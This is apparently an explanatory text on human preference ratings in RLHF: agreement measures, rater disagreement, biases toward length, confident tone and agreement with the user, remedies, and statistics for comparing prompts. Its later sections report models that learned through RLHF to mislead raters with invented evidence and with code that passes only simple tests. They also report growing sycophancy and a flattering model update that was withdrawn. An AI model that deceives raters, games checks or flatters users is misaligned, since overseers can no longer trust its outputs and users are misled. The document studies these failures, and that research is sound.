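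Raters who re-read a reply tended to agree more with the others, while long reading times and frequent moves between sections went with lower agreement. Two replies of similar quality would cause both slow reading and disagreement, so time spent is a poor measure of a rater's quality. A minimum time can still catch people who don't read at all. De Langis and colleagues dropped the 1.9% of trials in which someone had read fewer than a tenth of the words.

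A rater who secretly uses a chatbot is harder to catch, because a chatbot will usually pass an easy hidden item. Comparing the rater's answers with other people's may not help either. In Lyu and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, matched the most common choice of three human raters 66.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a fourth human rater. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found that language models tended to agree with one another more than people did. If several raters used chatbots, the agreement rate could therefore rise even though the data no longer recorded human judgments.

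Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their weakest raters. Leaving out the remaining raters with lower agreement afterwards did not improve the reward model. Raters had also marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. The less confident judgments were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them. A judgment that is right 65% of the time carries some information, and deleting it leaves the reward model with fewer examples. These raters had already been through training and dismissals, so the result doesn't show that either step is unnecessary.

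### Agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Its weakness is that two raters can agree often by luck. Suppose two people mark 100 of the leasing assistant's replies as good or bad:

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater 1: bad | 7 | 5 | 12 |
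| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies, so the agreement rate is 85%. But both of them say "good" nearly all the time, and two people who did that without reading anything would agree often too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping the same overall share of "good" and "bad". Both would say "good" with probability 0.88 × 0.87 and "bad" with probability 0.12 × 0.13, so p_e is about 0.78. Kappa is then about 0.31, where 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

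The low kappa points to a real problem. Of the 20 replies that at least one rater called bad, both raters called only 5 bad. A developer who wants to find bad replies can't rely on either rater alone, despite their 85% agreement overall. If good and bad replies had been about equally common and the raters had still split on 15, kappa would have been about 0.70. Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

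On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. With the quadratic weights that Dsouza and Kovatchev used, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, even if each has judged only some of the items:

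α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between judgments of the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset. The developer chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha can count larger differences between ratings as greater disagreement. For the 100 leasing replies, D_o is 0.15. The two raters together said "good" 175 times and "bad" 25 times, so D_e, the probability that two of those 200 judgments picked at random differ, is 0.22. Alpha is therefore 0.32, almost the same as kappa. Dsouza and Kovatchev switched from kappa to alpha when they pooled four judgments of each item, because Cohen's kappa works with only two. A negative alpha means judgments of the same output differed more than randomly drawn judgments would.

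### Published agreement rates

| Study | Task | Who is compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four outputs | Researchers with each other | about 60% |
| | | Researchers with hired raters | 38% (sentiment), 46% (Reddit summaries) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries | Raters with each other | 72% |
| | | Raters with researchers | 73% |
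| | | Most common choice of three raters with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Outputs for customers' requests | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| | | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2024 | Better of two outputs, or a tie | One rater with the most common choice of three others | 67.0% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Better of two outputs, or no preference | Two computer science students | 59% |
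| Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025 | Correct or incorrect | All three experts | 75% |

These figures measure different things. Yasunaga and colleagues' 75% is the share of answers on which all three raters agreed. When three people answer yes or no and one dissents, one of the three pairs still agrees, so 75% unanimity equals 83% agreement between two raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev's 59% counts it as a disagreement when one rater chooses "A" and another chooses "no preference". If "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer, the rate is 81%. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which someone was indifferent, which also raises the rate.

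Two people guessing at random agree 25% of the time when choosing among four outputs and 50% of the time when choosing between two. Correcting for this with the kappa formula allows a rough comparison between the two OpenAI summarization projects. Kappa between researchers was similar in both, at 0.47 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Between hired raters and researchers, kappa on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.46. The outputs and the raters had also changed, but the rise is what one would expect if closer supervision brought the raters up to the researchers' own level of consistency.

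Much of the variation in agreement comes from how hard the outputs are to compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The easiest comparisons paired a human summary with one that an early model generated with a fair amount of randomness, while the hardest paired two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model. An agreement rate can therefore fall during a project because the outputs are getting closer in quality.

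Agreement also varies with the kind of request. Lyu and colleagues' raters agreed 74.3% of the time on questions about numerical data and 73.8% on extracting information from a text, but only 62.6% on brainstorming and 59.5% on open questions. Random choice would have scored 48.2%. The researchers' explanation is that open-ended answers differ in content, detail and tone at once, and people weigh these differently.

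### What agreement implies about accuracy

High agreement is useful mainly as a sign that raters are right. If a comparison has one correct answer, every rater finds it with the same probability p, and errors are independent, then two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so 73% agreement would mean that each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%. For a majority of five, the probability is about 97%. The equation also has a second solution, p ≈ 0.16, in which raters are usually wrong, and we can't rule it out from the agreement rate alone.

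The assumption of independence fails when some comparisons are harder than others. If 46% of pairs were so clear that every rater got them right, and the other 54% were so close that every rater guessed at random, two raters would still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%). Each would be right 73% of the time, not the 84% that independence implies. A majority vote of three raters would do no better, because on the close pairs it would still be right only half the time.

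Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough test of this. Taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' errors were independent and the researchers were as accurate as the raters, agreement would have risen to about 78%. In the coin-toss case, it would have stayed at 72%. The independent model was therefore a fair approximation for those summaries. The team still usually collected only one judgment per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

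This test can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share, such as favoring confident answers, so finding those requires other methods. If everyone prefers the leasing assistant's warm reply and nobody checks the date, agreement is 100% but accuracy is zero. The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is doubtful for much of what raters judge.

### Why raters disagree

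Some disagreements come from slips, such as a misclick or a misread date. A majority vote among three judgments will usually correct a slip, and hidden test items will reveal the raters who make too many.

Other disagreements come from vague criteria. "Helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Collecting more judgments won't fix this, because each rater is answering a different question. Repeating items won't reveal it either, since a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. The developer has to ask raters how they understand the word, or look for groups of raters who differ in the same direction on the same kind of item. Yasunaga and colleagues' gain from rewriting the instructions suggests how much the wording can matter.

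Raters who understand the task in the same way can also disagree because they want different things. Stiennon and colleagues describe a Reddit post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covered her worries about the dress and the bridesmaids but included a false claim that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was entirely accurate but covered only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three the second. Neither group had made a mistake, because the instructions ranked essence above accuracy but gave no fixed rule for trading one against the other. A majority vote reduces a split like this to a single label, although some reward models can represent the disagreement.

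Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether disagreements gather on a fixed set of difficult items, using 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, each with a conversation and two possible replies. Two of 33 graduate students judged each item, rating both replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choosing between them. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for graded choices, so the study does not support the common view that choices are more reliable.

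However, the students disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart. Ratings used the 1-to-5 scale, and choices used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". About 10% of ratings and 13% of choices were ambiguous, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on how the question is asked than on the item. Their evidence is weakened by having only two raters per item, since a single slip can make an item ambiguous in one format and not the other. Perhaps more telling, the students often contradicted themselves. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer.

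Without the ambiguous items, the study's weighted kappa rises to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for choices, which the researchers take as a sign of high quality. But removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise kappa, and it doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

### Ratings without a settled preference

People can also answer without having had a preference beforehand. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in RLHF data and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine judgments. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.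 Later work found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request is. In PRISM they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. For 44 of the 136, the input, the reply and the model were exactly the same. They sorted these 44 cases into four types and proposed a way of handling each type:

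| Type | Cases | Example (one person's scores) | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" that offers help: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeats the input: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
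| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The greeting is the most striking case, because the person used the whole scale on a reply that offers almost nothing to judge. The neutral reply about Kanye, however, can reasonably seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one reply over another in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible, but they object to treating the greeting scores the same way.

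The researchers chose the 44 cases in this table because their scores conflicted, so the 25 cases with no preference do not show that 57% of all ratings reflect no preference. All the conflicts over generic content fell into the no-preference type because its definition includes conflicts over content that gives no basis for a preference. Some conflicts may also have arisen because the same response was rated alongside different alternatives. Scores for translations change with what else is on the screen, and a greeting could similarly score 50 next to a better one and 100 next to a worse one.

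PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so the researchers compared each person's scores for requests that meant the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the two as equally dangerous. A rater who knows little about reactors might mistake the second for an engineering problem, in which case the inconsistency would reflect missing knowledge rather than the lack of a preference. In a small additional survey with reworded requests, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores.

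Raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms did not look random, so it may not average out over many raters as random errors would. The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. A developer training a model to refuse harmful requests would thus get noticeably different training data depending on which raters they kept.

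It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale itself. Removing inconsistent raters could then just give more weight to strict ones. Screening raters beforehand would not help much, because their demographics, politics, psychological traits and behavior explained little or none of the inconsistency, so detecting it would require repeated or reworded items.

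Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that better statistical models, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a separate error rate for each rater, could handle the problem. They agree that such models exist, but reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean toward leniency. Another objection is that RLHF already works well and inconsistencies average out. They reply that systematic errors may not average out, and their evidence on harm scores supports this, though only for one dataset.

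Inattention is unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies in the ratings. The researchers point out that these persisted among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear items, and that they varied with wording and content. Still, a rater may take care over an item about a reactor but not over a greeting. The researchers concede that testing every judgment would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of items. They also accept that human ratings may matter less as developers train more on tasks a program can check, but note that safety training, personalization and evaluation still rely on people.

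It is unknown how common these problems are outside the two datasets, and nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model. The closest evidence is discouraging, since Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by leaving out raters who agreed less with others. But they filtered on agreement between raters, which differs from consistency because a rater who disagrees with everyone else can still give the same answer every time.

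## Systematic errors in human judgements

Raters can agree and still be wrong, and adding more raters reduces chance variation without correcting a bias they share. Suppose the leasing assistant's warm reply gives the wrong date, and each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it to the flat, correct one. A majority of three raters then picks the wrong reply 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

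A rater's impression of how much better output A is than output B can be written as a sum:

impression = true difference + shared bias + individual error

If raters' individual errors are independent, averaging over n raters reduces the typical size of those errors by a factor of √n, but it doesn't reduce a bias the raters share. A shared bias affects a comparison only when the two outputs differ in the feature that causes it. For example, a preference for long answers has no effect when both replies are 60 words long, but if prompt A's replies are always twice as long as prompt B's, it favours A in every comparison. Shared bias is also worse for training than random error, because a reward model can learn a consistent preference for length but can't learn to predict random mistakes such as misclicks.

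### Length, formatting, openings and position

Raters usually favor longer answers, up to a point. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that scores for overall quality rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Stiennon and colleagues, in their work on summaries, also found that length accounted for part of the trained model's advantage.

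It is hard to say how much of the preference for longer answers is bias, because longer answers often contain more useful content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at three intended levels of quality, and the better output of a pair was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. Raters preferred the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply picking the longer text. In a follow-up, 12 of the raters judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had reversed which output was longer. The researchers write that even this doesn't isolate the bias, since rewriting a text to a new length may also change its quality.

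Length is not a reliable sign of accuracy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. Some report more factual errors in the later parts of long outputs, while another found that longer descriptions contain no more invented details. Length may also explain less of people's choices than is often assumed. Oprea and Bâra (*Preference learning in shades of gray*, 2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons and found that surface features such as length had weak effects on their own, though combinations of features influenced the results.

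Lambert lists formatting habits alongside length as biases that are relatively easy to detect and reduce in training. A program can count headings and bullet points as easily as words. He also describes prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the choice. The work he cites examined reward models, so it is only indirect evidence about people, but it is consistent with de Langis and colleagues' finding that raters tend to skip the later parts of replies. Position on the screen hardly affected Zouhar and colleagues' translators, but it is a bigger concern with LLM judges.

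### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested tone directly by giving five language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each output. The researchers then checked about 300 outputs to estimate the true number of errors. The table leaves out outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Requested style | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
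|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors roughly twice as often in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, while crowdworkers reported them less than a third as often. The cautious outputs probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but that can't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them. The researchers' figures are imprecise because they labelled about 60 outputs per style. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as useful but not strictly unbiased.

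Ratings of assertiveness were also strongly correlated with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is perfect). This could mean that raters reward confidence, or that good answers sound confident. An earlier experiment in the same paper helps explain how raters can overlook confident errors. One group of raters scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, and another group checked them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Details that contradicted the request lowered it much less, as did factual errors, which are harder to spot than a refusal.

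Hosking and colleagues suspected that RLHF makes models more assertive. The RLHF-trained Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Agreement with the user's view

Sycophancy could enter training data if raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed the probability of winning with the others held constant:

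P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the feature's weight, estimated from the data. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though its exact rank depended on the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Together, the 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

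However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview judge whether the user's claim was valid and score each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly agrees). The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

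| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In two of the datasets, much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception. When users described a dispute or a moral question and were in the wrong, voters favored, by a wide margin, the answer that took the user's side. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8% on low-stakes claims to 16.3% on high-stakes ones, while in Anthropic's data it shrank from 12.5% to 2.9%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the setting matters, because people voting on their own conversations may pick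 the answer they personally like, while raters in a study of values may judge more critically.

Their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 6 points. Sharma and colleagues held other features constant, whereas these gaps may partly reflect agreeable answers being longer or better written. The gaps also depend on the grader, which matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of test items. Still, both studies suggest that the average preference for agreement is modest and varies with the rater and the material being rated.

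Even a modest human preference for sycophantic answers can affect a model trained on it. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so human comparisons weren't the only cause. When the researchers instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms they measured declined. Both declined more when the researchers first added a request for truthfulness to the conversation that the reward model scored. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

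### Answers that raters can't check

A rater who can't check a claim can judge it only by its presentation. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational". They told a model to write 4,096 persuasive defenses of each one, then used a reward model to select the best. Crowdworkers without internet access compared that defense with an answer that explained the error. They usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

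The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment measures persuasion rather than flattery. The conditions were unusually difficult, since the false answers were the best of 4,096 attempts to deceive. Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human comparisons, also made errors. It scored the false defense above a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, and above a correction with an explanation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

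Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF could teach a model to exploit this weakness without anyone telling it to deceive. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which the researchers checked with about 34 tests per problem.

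They trained models with 7 billion weights. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

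Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, and ten students experienced in Python judged the programs. All had passed a training round and earned more for correct verdicts. Readers had three minutes per answer, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

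| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed, so the rise in approval came from raters accepting more wrong outputs. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the trained model being given harder questions. Less effort from raters doesn't explain it either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

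After RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics and quotations. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests raters tended to try. One such program passed all the rater's tests but failed 73% of the full set. The model before RLHF had written a better program for the same problem, but it failed the rater's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, correctness improved and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

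The researchers note that they tested only two domains, a narrow range of rater skill, and right-or-wrong verdicts. A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model in training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Training therefore had almost no way to reward correct answers, though it could still reward plausible arguments.

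Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they went back to shortened passages and hid the text from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the text. But they reran only one of the three experiments and used no human raters, so we don't know how many people would have accepted the 28% of answers that were still wrong.

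In a reply that appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that truncation is common in RLHF software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They deliberately kept the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention either condition. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how far this experiment shows it happening.

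The reading results are therefore best treated as a case in which neither the model nor its reward could depend on the evidence. The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. None of these problems affects the acceptance rates from before RLHF, when raters already approved 30% of the wrong programs and more than 40% of the wrong reading answers. A developer who asks people to compare two prompts on tasks like these should expect such errors even without RLHF.

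### Remedies

Asking about accuracy and style separately makes raters think about errors they might otherwise ignore. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the overall scores from people who had checked for specific errors reflected almost all of those errors more closely than the scores from people who hadn't. But raters' answers to one question still influence their answers to others. The researchers included outputs written for a different request, which should have lost marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, and raters marked them down for both. The crowdworkers also overlooked most factual errors in assertive outputs, even though they were asked about factual accuracy separately.

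The raters had also been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. A search engine is of little use at that pace. Putting the evidence next to the output would help more. For the leasing assistant, the screen could show a calendar with the date of the customer's message marked, and raters could say which date "two weeks from Thursday" means before they see the replies. This catches only the faults that the developer has thought of. A tool can also give false reassurance, as it did for programmers whose own tests passed on faulty code.

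More time should help when the limit keeps raters from reading the source. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The study didn't vary the time allowed, so it can't show how many errors an extra ten minutes would have prevented. More time would probably help less with checking programs, because a rater who has thought of only simple tests may not think of harder ones. Longer checks also cost more money, and a developer can save some by using them only for outputs that make factual claims.

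Experts notice errors that other people don't know to look for. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary outputs, nearly five times the crowdworkers' rate, though they may also have checked more carefully. But the experienced programmers in Wen and colleagues' study still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Experts can also share a bias of their own, such as a liking for technical language, which adding more experts won't remove. Critiques written by an AI model can also help raters find errors.

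To reduce sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative groups of raters and balancing the data so that it doesn't mostly reward agreement where users need correcting. They predict a benefit but did not test it by training a model on rebalanced data. Rebalancing requires someone to decide which of the users' claims are wrong.

Length is easier to correct for, because a program can measure it exactly. The developer adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

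P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β(L_A − L_B))

Here s is a prompt's score, L is the length of its reply in words, and β is the effect of each extra word, estimated from all comparisons together. Suppose prompt A wins 62% of comparisons, its replies are always 50 words longer, and comparisons between other prompts give a β of 0.006. A win rate of 62% corresponds to a score gap of 0.49. Length accounts for 50 × 0.006 = 0.30 of this gap, and the remaining 0.19 corresponds to a win rate of about 55% at equal length.

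This correction for length needs comparisons in which length and quality vary separately. If the developer had only these two prompts, and A's replies were always 50 words longer, the formula couldn't separate the effect of a better prompt from the effect of longer replies. The correction also treats every extra word as padding. If prompt A's replies are longer because they usefully repeat the appointment back as a calendar date, the correction underrates the prompt.

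## Comparing and improving prompts with human ratings

A developer could compare the leasing assistant's two prompts by trying a few messages on each and keeping the one that looks better. But a handful of messages can't distinguish a better prompt from a lucky reply, and the developer knows which prompt is new. A fairer comparison takes six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real customer messages and keep it fixed, so that both prompts face the same ones. Extra messages about rare problems, such as relative dates, go in a separate group with its own results.
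2. Run both prompts on every message with the same model, settings and apartment listings.
3. Hide which prompt produced each reply, and shuffle which one appears on the left.
4. Ask raters which reply is better, with ties allowed, and whether each one is good enough to send.
5. Calculate prompt B's win rate and an interval around it.
6. Repeat the comparison on messages that played no part in writing or choosing the prompts.

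### What 60 wins out of 100 show

Suppose raters compare the replies to 100 different messages, one comparison per message and no ties, and prompt B wins 60. Another 100 messages would have given a somewhat different number. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is:

win rate ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w)/n)

Here w is the observed win rate and n is the number of comparisons. With w = 0.60 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true win rate in about 95% of experiments. Prompt B could therefore be much better than prompt A or hardly better at all.

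The developer can also calculate how often two equally good prompts would give a result this lopsided. If every comparison were a coin toss, one prompt or the other would win at least 60 times out of 100 in about 5.7% of experiments (an exact two-sided p-value of 0.057). Researchers often call a result significant only below 5%, so this one just misses, though evidence at 5.7% is hardly weaker than at 4.9%. A prompt is easy to change back, so a developer might reasonably deploy B on this evidence, but the same evidence would be weak support for a public claim that B is better.

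The developer can work out in advance how many comparisons to collect. If p is the true win rate, the number needed is roughly:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the prompts are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a true win rate of 60%, n is about 195, so the 100 comparisons above were too few to reliably detect a difference that size.

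Raters' mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed because they move the measured preference rate closer to 50%. If raters agree 73% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right about 84% of the time. They then choose prompt B in 84% of the cases where its reply is better and in 16% of the cases where it is worse. If B's reply is better in 60% of all cases, raters choose it in 0.84 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.40, or about 57%, of them.

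| Share of messages where B's reply is better | Comparisons needed, perfect raters | Win rate seen with 84% accuracy | Comparisons needed, 84% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 53% | 1,700 |
| 60% | 195 | 57% | 420 |
| 70% | 47 | 64% | 105 |

Small improvements take many comparisons to detect, because halving the win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. A developer with time for 100 comparisons should look for large differences, since an improved prompt that wins 55% of the time will usually go unnoticed.

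Stopping collection as soon as the result looks significant raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance to get one. If a developer checks five times, at equal intervals through the planned comparisons, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of comparisons beforehand and test once.

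### Repeated outputs and repeated ratings

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt and message can produce the right date on one run and the wrong date on the next. Suppose that for "two weeks from Thursday", prompt A gets the date right in 60% of runs and prompt B in 90%. If each prompt is run once, only B will be right 36% of the time, only A will be right 6% of the time, and they will tie 58% of the time. A developer who tries this message once will therefore probably miss B's advantage. A single run is also a poor test of whether a new prompt has fixed a problem. If the new prompt still fails in 20% of runs, one run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten runs will show at least one failure 89% of the time.

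For the overall win rate, extra runs help less than extra messages. If there are n messages and k pairs of replies for each, the variance of the win rate is:

V_messages / n + V_runs / (n × k)

V_messages is the variance in prompt B's win rate across messages, and V_runs is the variance between comparisons for the same message. Extra runs per message reduce only the error that comes from V_runs. The table uses assumed values of 0.08 for V_messages and 0.16 for V_runs, which add up to 0.24, the total variance for a 60% win rate.

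| Messages | Pairs of replies per message | Comparisons | Typical error in the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 4.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Even unlimited runs on the same 50 messages would leave an error of 4.0 points. When messages are plentiful, as they are for a busy assistant, it is better to have raters judge responses to new messages than repeated runs on the same ones. Repeated runs are useful when suitable messages are scarce, or when the developer needs to know how reliably a prompt handles a particular request.

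Several people rating the same pair of replies give even less new information, because they are all judging the same accident of wording. If prompt A happened to produce a wrong date, all five raters may mark it down, and the developer has still seen only one failure. The number of independent ratings that m ratings per pair are worth can be estimated from the correlation r between two raters' judgments of the same pair:

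effective number = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

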